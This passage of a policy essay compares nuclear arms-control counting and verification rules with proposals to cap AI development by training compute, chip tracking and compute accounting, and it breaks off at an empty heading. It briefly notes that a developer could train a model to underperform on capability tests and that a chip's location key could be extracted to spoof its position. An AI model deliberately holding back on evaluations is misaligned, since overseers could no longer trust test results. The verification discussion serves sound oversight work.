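Russia could have reused 90 SS-18 silos for single-warhead missiles, but only after pouring five metres of concrete into the bottom of each and fitting the top with a ring too narrow for an SS-18. It could also have kept 105 SS-19s with one warhead each instead of six.

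START II's ban on land-based MIRVs mainly affected Russia, which had most of its warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States could keep MIRVs on its submarines. Russia would have had to build many new single-warhead missiles to stay level. The US Senate approved START II in 1996. The Russian parliament waited until April 2000 and made its approval conditional on American acceptance of several 1997 agreements, including some on the ABM Treaty. The Senate never approved those agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

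The two countries had meanwhile signed the Moscow Treaty, which set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 but had no counting rules or inspections of its own.

### New START and declared warheads

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, dropped the assigned numbers for missiles. Each side declared how many warheads its missiles actually carried, and the total could not exceed 1,550. Each side could deploy up to 700 missiles and bombers and have up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed.

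Each country could make 18 inspections a year in the other, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so a false declaration could be detected.

That risk depended on how widely a country cheated. If one missile in five carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors checked ten missiles at random in a year, their chance of finding at least one would be:

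1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent

If only one missile in 20 was overloaded, the chance of detecting the cheating would fall to 40 per cent. The system was therefore good at detecting large-scale cheating but would probably miss cheating on a small scale.

Bombers remained the weak point in New START's counting rules. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, according to the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington research institute. This figure was a convention, because American bombers had not kept nuclear weapons on board in peacetime since the early 1990s and a count of what they carried would have been zero. The treaty also did not limit warheads in storage.

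In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation, and Russia stopped sharing data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own.

### One force under four rules

A small hypothetical force of present-day American weapons shows how much the rules differ. It has 50 Minuteman III missiles carrying one warhead each, with room for three; 20 Trident II missiles on a submarine carrying four each, with room for eight; and 10 B-52 bombers that can carry 20 cruise missiles each. The figures for what the force can deliver assume fully armed bombers, and the START I count assumes the owner has not formally declared lower warhead numbers for its missiles.

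| Rule | What it counts | Count as loaded | Count with every missile full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | 70 | 70 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers and bombers, all under the 1,320 ceiling | 80 | 80 |
| START I, 1991 | Warheads assigned to each type | 410 | 410 |
| New START, 2010 | Warheads on missiles, plus one per bomber | 140 | 320 |
| None | Weapons the force can deliver | 330 | 510 |

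The 1972 rule excludes the bombers and counts a single-warhead Minuteman the same as a Trident with eight. SALT II includes the bombers and counts every Minuteman as MIRVed, although none carries more than one warhead. START I attributes 310 warheads to the missiles, which carry 130, and 100 weapons to the bombers, which can carry 200. The New START count is exact for the missiles but far too low for the bombers.

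Filling the empty places on the missiles would add 180 warheads without any new launchers. Under START I this would not change the count, because the treaty already counted those places as if they held warheads. That rule was inaccurate, but it gave a country a reason to eliminate empty places. New START did not count them, so a country could meet the limit by moving warheads from its missiles into storage, then put them back once the limit lapsed.

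### How many warheads could go back

*The Aftermath*, an analysis the Federation of American Scientists published when New START expired, estimates how many warheads each side could return to its missiles, a process called uploading.

| Part of the force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | About 400 more | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 800 to 900 more in theory, 400 to 500 more realistically | 200 to 300 more |
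| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds |

Each of the 400 deployed American ICBMs carries one warhead, and about half could carry three. The United States also keeps 50 empty silos in working order. Its submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and can hold eight. Filling the submarine missiles completely would leave a president with fewer options for a limited strike, so the Federation of American Scientists considers a smaller increase more likely.

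Bombers would be the quickest to arm, within days or weeks. The submarines would take many months because each has to return to port. Fully uploading the ICBMs would require money and staff, which delays in replacing the old missiles have already stretched. The United States could also reopen the four launch tubes it closed on each missile submarine to comply with New START. Congress provided $62 million for this in July 2025.

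*Life after New START* (2026) estimates that the United States could deploy about 3,500 warheads, up from 1,550. The FAS figures give a similar total if every missile and bomber carries its maximum load.

### Since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without an agreed limit on their long-range nuclear forces. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for one more year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Officials held last-minute talks, and *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

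Those six months produced no agreement. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the lapse on American readiness to use spare nuclear capacity, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026). In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused to hold talks under current conditions.

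TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the Air Force's Global Strike Command said it was prepared to load more warheads on the Minuteman III and restore nuclear weapons to the whole B-52 fleet if ordered. In April 2026, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told Congress in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that the ICBMs' "potential for multiple warhead upload" gave the country flexibility against several adversaries. Neither government appears to have announced that it has begun adding warheads, though a modest increase could go unnoticed without inspections or data exchanges.

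Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders set no timetable. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. China has usually demanded deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. Xi did not repeat that demand in Shenzhen, which may be a small opening for negotiations.

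### The 2026 argument over limits

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, argued for accepting Putin's one-year offer. Two days before the treaty expired, she told the Senate that another year would not interfere with American preparations against China and would keep Russia from adding warheads to its missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era*. In FP4A's *Statement on the Expiration of New START* (2026), she added that Russia had the capacity and experience to upload warheads quickly. FAS estimates that the United States could realistically add 800 to 900 warheads to its missiles and Russia 600 to 700, so her case depends on Russia uploading faster.

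Knox (2026) argues in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that both sides should keep the limits while they negotiate a new treaty. She warns that without the limits, each country could deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks, and their deployed forces could double within a few years.

A main reason opponents give for letting the limits go is that a treaty with Russia alone does not constrain China, which Gebara expects to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* reports that a bipartisan commission recommended in 2023 that the United States plan to add warheads to its ICBMs, reopen submarine missile tubes and return more B-52s to a nuclear role. In *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (October 2026), Balzer wrote that the Trump administration would be right to add warheads and that adversaries'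 assessments of multiple-warhead ICBMs might strengthen the case. His argument is easier to accept for submarines than for silos, because extra warheads make each missile in a silo a more valuable target.

The experience of 2023 to 2026 only partly supports the other objection, that Russia cannot be trusted with limits nobody can enforce. After Russia stopped cooperating, the State Department concluded that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. A numerical limit therefore seems to have restrained Russia for a time even when verification was poor. However, American officials reached that judgement without inspectors, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how large an excess they could have missed.

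More countries are also acquiring MIRVs, and no treaty limits any of them. Britain and France have long had them on submarine missiles. China has them on some of its ICBMs, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China is producing more warheads for future missiles. India tested a MIRVed missile, the Agni-V, in March 2024. Pakistan has tested one called Ababeel, and North Korea claimed a successful test of multiple warheads in June 2024, which South Korea disputed.

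A successor to New START would probably have to do without inspectors at first. *Life after New START* points out that inspections require a formal treaty, partly to give inspectors legal immunity, while governments could exchange data without one. Deep Cuts, a group of American, Russian and German experts, judges that satellites can still check limits like New START's 700 and 800 on missiles, bombers and launchers, but that a limit of 1,550 warheads is much harder to check. Under "Cooperative Technical Means", a proposal that FAS describes, countries would use government or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and bombers.

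## What an agreement on AI could count

Governments that wanted to limit advanced AI would have much the same problem as the SALT negotiators. They would care most about what an AI system can do, but nobody can measure that from outside the building where the system runs. Proposals therefore usually start with computing power, because few firms make the chips, the largest data centres are hard to hide, and developers can count the calculations used to train a system.

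### From chips to models

An AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its performance on examples or tasks. They can then run the model, a process called inference, or copy its weights to other machines.

Training and inference take an enormous number of simple calculations, and AI chips are processors designed to do many of these at once. Proposals often use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit. One H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision. A data centre houses AI chips, often thousands of them, and the equipment that connects, powers and cools them.

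Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a rule applies. At half their 8-bit peak, 10,000 H100 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours.

### Five possible counts

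| Quantity | What it measures | Who could check it | Closest counterpart in 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | Capacity to train and run models | Inspectors, or devices on the chips | Missiles |
| Data-centre power | Size of a site | Satellites and electricity records | Silos |
| Training compute per model | Arithmetic invested in one model | The developer, with inspectors or devices checking its records | Throw-weight |
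| Compute spent running models | Amount of work models are doing | Monitors inside data centres | None |
| Tested capability | What a model can do | Testers with access to the model | Warheads |

A data centre is most like a silo, since it stays in one place, takes months to build and is visible from orbit. Capability corresponds to the warheads, which each side feared but could not see inside a closed silo. Training compute is more like throw-weight. It affects how much designers can achieve, but the result also depends on their methods. A limit on training compute would therefore restrict capability more directly than a limit on data centres, but it would be harder to check.

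Inference has no good counterpart in SALT I, because a missile carried a fixed number of warheads and could be used only once, while the owner of a trained model can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

### Finding data centres

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how large a data centre must be before other countries could find it. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. It includes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The table below gives the paper's estimates and the time a hidden site of each size would need to exceed that limit, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

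| H100s at the site | Prospects of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services could probably find it | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Permitted without monitoring | 2 years |

Satellites could not enforce a limit this low. If they reliably found only sites with at least 10,000 H100s, a slightly smaller hidden site could perform more than 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, over 80 times the limit. To rely on satellites alone, governments would have to set the limit at around 10²⁶ FLOP or accept that cheating was possible.

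Data centre construction might also give less warning than silo construction did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites data showing that the fastest construction of a leading-edge data centre took about four months. The fastest planned construction of a site using a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would take 12 months. Soviet ICBM silos took roughly 14 to 17 months to build.

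A satellite can photograph a data center and its cooling equipment, and thermal images can help show how much power the center uses. But power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Power use is an even poorer guide to whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Tracking chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Several smaller data centres may be able to train a model together, so a country could spread a prohibited project over many sites. The chip supply chain is also narrow, and its leading manufacturer is the Taiwanese company TSMC.

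Counting AI chips at the factory would reverse the reasoning of Gerard Smith's committee, which in 1969 preferred to count launchers because nobody could count missiles accurately. Missile factories were inside the country that wanted to hide their output. Most advanced AI chips come from a few factories outside both the United States and mainland China, so inspectors could record each chip before it reached its owner. But China is trying to expand its own production, and an agreement would have to cover those factories too.

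Factory records would not account for chips already sold, so inspectors would have to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they allowed physical access.

A chip could also report its own location by answering coded signals from servers around the world, which would time its replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This would show roughly where a chip is without a visit from inspectors. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart say the method would probably need more secure chips than those available when they wrote.

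### Checking what the chips are doing

Even an exact count of chips would not show how their owner used them. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a record of what its chips do. Inspectors then verify enough of the record to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a prohibited training run.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of that total. Inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the data centre's chip-hours to rule out a single violation.

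The two countries could check entries in the register by rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both trust. They might also limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that a model produces, but not the much larger volume of data that groups of chips must exchange to train a model together.

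Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale computing:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

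They treat satellite images, the main method in 1972, only as a supplement to these.

The methods that rely on people could give some assurance soon because they have precedents and need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues think a country could probably evade the methods that rely on chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that most of the methods they review need years of research before anyone could use them. An agreement in the near future would therefore rely mainly on physical access, which Moscow refused to grant in 1970.

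Inspections can protect some secrets, as when START I inspectors counted reentry vehicles under covers that hid their design. Engineers are trying to do the same for AI with secure processors that would confirm what a chip is doing without revealing the model or its data. One type would sit beside an existing chip and destroy it if someone tampered with the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version of this device could be ready after less than two years of design and testing.

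### Counting use and testing capability

An agreement could also limit the amount of compute spent running models. This would be hard to verify because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model, and anyone with the weights and enough chips could run another. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. This could not work for models whose weights are already public.

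Testing comes closest to measuring what governments care about. An agreement could limit how well a model may perform on difficult tasks in areas such as hacking or biological weapons design, and a verifier could test the model on them. The verifier would have to be sure that the tested model was the one in use, and both sides would have to protect their secrets. Secure areas on some existing chips, which run only code both sides have approved, could help with both problems, though they may not withstand attacks by a determined government.

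Interpreting test results is the harder problem. A model may score poorly only because the testers asked the wrong questions or because the developer trained it to hold back. American analysts had a similar difficulty with Soviet missile tests, since a country could test a missile without showing everything it could do. But they could observe those tests without Soviet permission, whereas testers of an AI model would need the developer's cooperation.

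Testing also comes too late for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous models from existing. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. They chose training compute as "an available proxy" because it is relatively easy to define and measure.

### Thresholds already in law

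Several governments use training compute to decide which developers have additional duties. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk.

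California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the operations used to modify them later. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety policies. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10²⁶. The US government had used the same figure for reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

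Developers can legally exceed any of these thresholds, which determine who must report or take precautions. Setting one slightly too high or too low is therefore less serious than it would be for a ban. The thresholds also rely mainly on developers to calculate their own totals. That is reasonable within a country whose courts and regulators can demand records, but a rival government would want more than a company's own figures.

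### The November 2025 draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower threshold and bans anything above it. The United States and China would lead a coalition and together control its council, where each would have a veto.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
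| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The coalition could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. It could also adjust the thresholds as circumstances changed.

The draft agreement would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the limit on unmonitored chips supports the limits on training. The draft measures chips by speed rather than number, so a country could not evade the limit by replacing slow chips with an equal number of fast ones. It also limits the chips' combined memory, to make it harder to train a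 large model on many small groups of chips.

Countries would have 120 days to register these chips and move them into declared facilities. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. The draft takes the term "national technical means" from the Cold War treaties but extends it to intelligence gathered through computer networks.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would push AI training below its 2025 level rather than freeze it there. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and partly because training methods could improve. The second reason is also why they would restrict some AI research.

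Scher and colleagues compare their proposed treaty with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped ships they already had. The Interim Agreement required much less and still took two and a half years to negotiate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist and propose reaching it in stages.

They would keep the restrictions for as long as AI remained catastrophically dangerous, possibly decades. Finke would instead keep the limit for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at the start. When the period ended, the organisation would specify what had to happen before the limit could rise. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with six under the Interim Agreement. The four months is based on how quickly a rival could build a data centre.

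### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same arrangements. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

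By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the US and China had begun a dialogue on AI (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation.

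None of these published arrangements limits chips, training compute or capability, and a limit does not seem close. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on 19 November that the two leaders were taking different public positions.

### Whether to cap AI at all

Critics object that counting and capping works for weapons but not for a general-purpose technology like AI. A missile silo has one use, so freezing the number of silos did not restrict civilian industry. Hospitals, laboratories and ordinary businesses also use AI chips. Private companies own many of these chips, and inspectors could learn their commercial secrets. A government that accepts a limit on its missiles might still refuse a limit on chips that slowed its economy.

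This objection is strongest against a cap on the number of chips or on data-centre power, which would restrict every use. The draft treaty tries to avoid this by limiting new training while letting people run existing models. It would still prevent companies from developing better general-purpose models for medicine or education, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would sacrifice benefits and impose costs on industry. Their case for accepting these losses depends on their belief that the danger is extreme. Someone who thinks the risk is small would have little reason to accept the treaty, even if inspectors could verify it well.

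Governments could instead monitor AI to warn each other, without capping anything. Each could declare its large data centres, announce training runs above a certain size and share the results of safety tests. The superpowers made a similar agreement during SALT, in September 1971. They promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents and of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory towards the other, but limited no weapons. The 2026 incident channel is a more modest measure of the same kind.

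Monitoring would make it less important to choose exactly the right threshold, and countries could keep the benefits of new models. But it would not stop anyone from training larger models, and a government that learns its rival is training a much larger one may respond by doing the same. American officials had good warning of the Soviet missile buildup in the 1960s, and this strengthened their case for MIRVs.

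The two approaches need much of the same equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that most of the work of verifying any rule is identifying which models, data and code a developer used. Governments could therefore begin by monitoring and decide later whether to add a cap. But they would have to build the inspection system early, since Scher and colleagues expect chips to become harder to track as they spread.

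## Whether AI capability would grow under a fixed count

A limit on training compute would leave developers free to get better results from the same number of operations, much as the Interim Agreement left missile designers free to fit more warheads into the same silos. Finke expects AI to keep improving under such a limit, even one set below the compute developers commonly use, because their data and algorithms would still get better. The pace of improvement is much less certain, as recent estimates of how much more developers get from the same compute each year range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold.

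### Better algorithms and data

Researchers usually measure this progress by the compute it saves. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the term, a new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of three if the old method needs three times as many operations to train an equally good model.

For some time the standard figure was a threefold saving in compute each year, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains from post-training, in which they train the model further on chosen examples and tasks.

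Anson Ho, that study's lead author, reviewed the newer evidence in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because few companies publish their training compute and models soon outgrow the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to compare them. Ho suspects that better data explains more of the gain than better algorithms do.

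The effect is clearer in individual models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft treaty. The post tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each of about a dozen capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. One reader of the full post objected that its detailed results ranged from about 1.2-fold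 to more than 19,000-fold a year, too wide a spread for a reliable method. The same reader still forecast that the compute needed would fall roughly thirteenfold over the following year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a much lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year. This figure combines three estimates for training models with one for running them. The estimate for running models comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which derived it from falling prices after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

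Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to repeat something a larger model has already done. Repeating is easier than doing it first, since followers know the goal is possible and can learn from the larger model. A cap would allow catch-up until the permitted models matched the best older ones, and after that developers would have to make new advances without more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure improvement at a fixed level of training compute directly, and its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale.

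### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Developers can have a strong model write examples and train a smaller one on them, a technique loosely called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from patchy evidence that distillation probably cuts the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold. The reduction for a single narrow skill can be much larger.

The technique works less well when the model being trained is smaller. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the models trained on its outputs, one with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

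Distillation would help most in the first years of a cap. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, including the dozens that developers had trained above its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A company could train a permitted model on their outputs to recover some of the capability that the cap was meant to restrict. The permitted model could not become much more capable than the larger ones this way, because distillation only transfers what they can already do.

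The usual count hides this saving because it includes the smaller model's training compute but not the larger model's. A stricter rule could count both toward the smaller model's total, much as START I counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads assigned to its type. This rule would be hard to enforce because the examples are ordinary text or code, and an inspector might not be able to tell what wrote them.

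### More computation and better tools at run time

A trained model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer. Reasoning models rely on this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They arrived at roughly the same time as a 90 per cent acceleration in capability growth, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024.

The most careful measurements are by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their colleagues. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave existing models far larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

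| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
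| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the two small software gains partly reflect budgets that were already large. In hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets than older ones, so run-time compute may become more useful as models improve.

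Extra computation brings diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but at large budgets each tenfold increase added less than the one before.

The effect of tools is harder to measure separately, but McFadyen and colleagues tested one simple aid, a signal indicating whether the model's answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points with the signal and by 9 without it. A program that checks code or a proof could give a model the same kind of help without further training.

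### Many agents on the same chips

Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts in parallel helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks in which each step changes the files or systems the model is working on. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results.

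A fixed stock of chips can nevertheless support more agents each year. Tadepalli's main source implies that the compute needed to run a model at a given level of capability falls about 3.2-fold annually. The hardware is also improving. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, by a measure that includes memory and the links between chips, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. An agreement that limited only operations per second would therefore not have counted a large part of the year's growth.

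### What a fixed cap would buy

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a developer who stays at the cap can match what would once have taken this many times as much compute:

multiple = 2^(t ÷ h)

With the older halving time of eight months, the multiple is 2.8 after one year and 23 after three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates, whose halving times all fall between six and eight months. The table uses the newer figures instead.

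| Estimate | Halving time | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 9 months | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Epoch AI, low end | 12 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Epoch AI, high end | 2.1 months | 50 times | 125,000 times |
| MIRI, median | about 3 months | 16 times | about 4,000 times |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2 months | 60 times | about 200,000 times |

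The largest three-year figures are not believable as forecasts for a capped industry. They are extrapolated from a short period of catch-up, when the developers who were behind had ever larger models to learn from.

Even the low estimates imply faster growth than missile warheads saw under SALT I. Between the end of 1972 and the end of 1977, roughly the term of the Interim Agreement, American missile warheads increased about 1.7-fold and Soviet ones 1.8-fold. With a halving time of nine months, AI developers would pass both multiples in about eight months. A sixfold increase, which the Soviet Union achieved between 1970 and 1989, would take them about two years.

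However, these multiples do not measure the same thing. Ten warheads can strike ten targets, but a model with the equivalent of ten times the training compute is not ten times as capable in any obvious sense. A better comparison uses the length of task a model can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

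*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) splits that growth into two sources:

growth in time horizon = sensitivity to compute × (growth in compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

A cap stops growth in compute but lets software keep improving. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in the horizon to software (range 31 to 71 per cent). If software kept improving at the same pace, the horizon would double about every nine and a half months. After three years it would be 14 times as long, or 6 to 60 times across the range. These multiples are still well above those for warheads, but they rest on data from few models and offer little evidence about work outside software and research.

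The pace of growth might also change. Tadepalli examines whether AI could speed up its own development with the number of chips and human researchers fixed. AI would have to take over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work did not hold back progress, and each doubling of total research effort would have to at least double efficiency. Efficiency has grown by 0.92 log points a year and research staff by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, just above the 1 that the second condition requires. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability.

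### Where the warhead comparison is too mild

Throw-weight limited the Soviet buildup, and American officials could estimate that limit. In 1973 James Schlesinger thought the Soviet Union could put at most about 20 small warheads on a large missile, and it stopped at ten. No one has a comparable estimate of how much capability 10²⁴ operations can produce. There must be some limit, but it could be close to what today's best methods achieve or very far above it.

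MIRVs also needed flight tests, which American radars and listening posts could observe. An AI experiment runs inside a data centre and looks much like any other computation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, stress that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, because the two missiles looked the same from outside but had different warheads. No equivalent instrument exists for detecting a dangerous AI capability.

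The growth would also be harder to undo than the warhead buildup. The United States later removed warheads from its missiles, and inspectors could confirm it, but no government can take back a better training method once many people know it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse.

### What a cap would hold back

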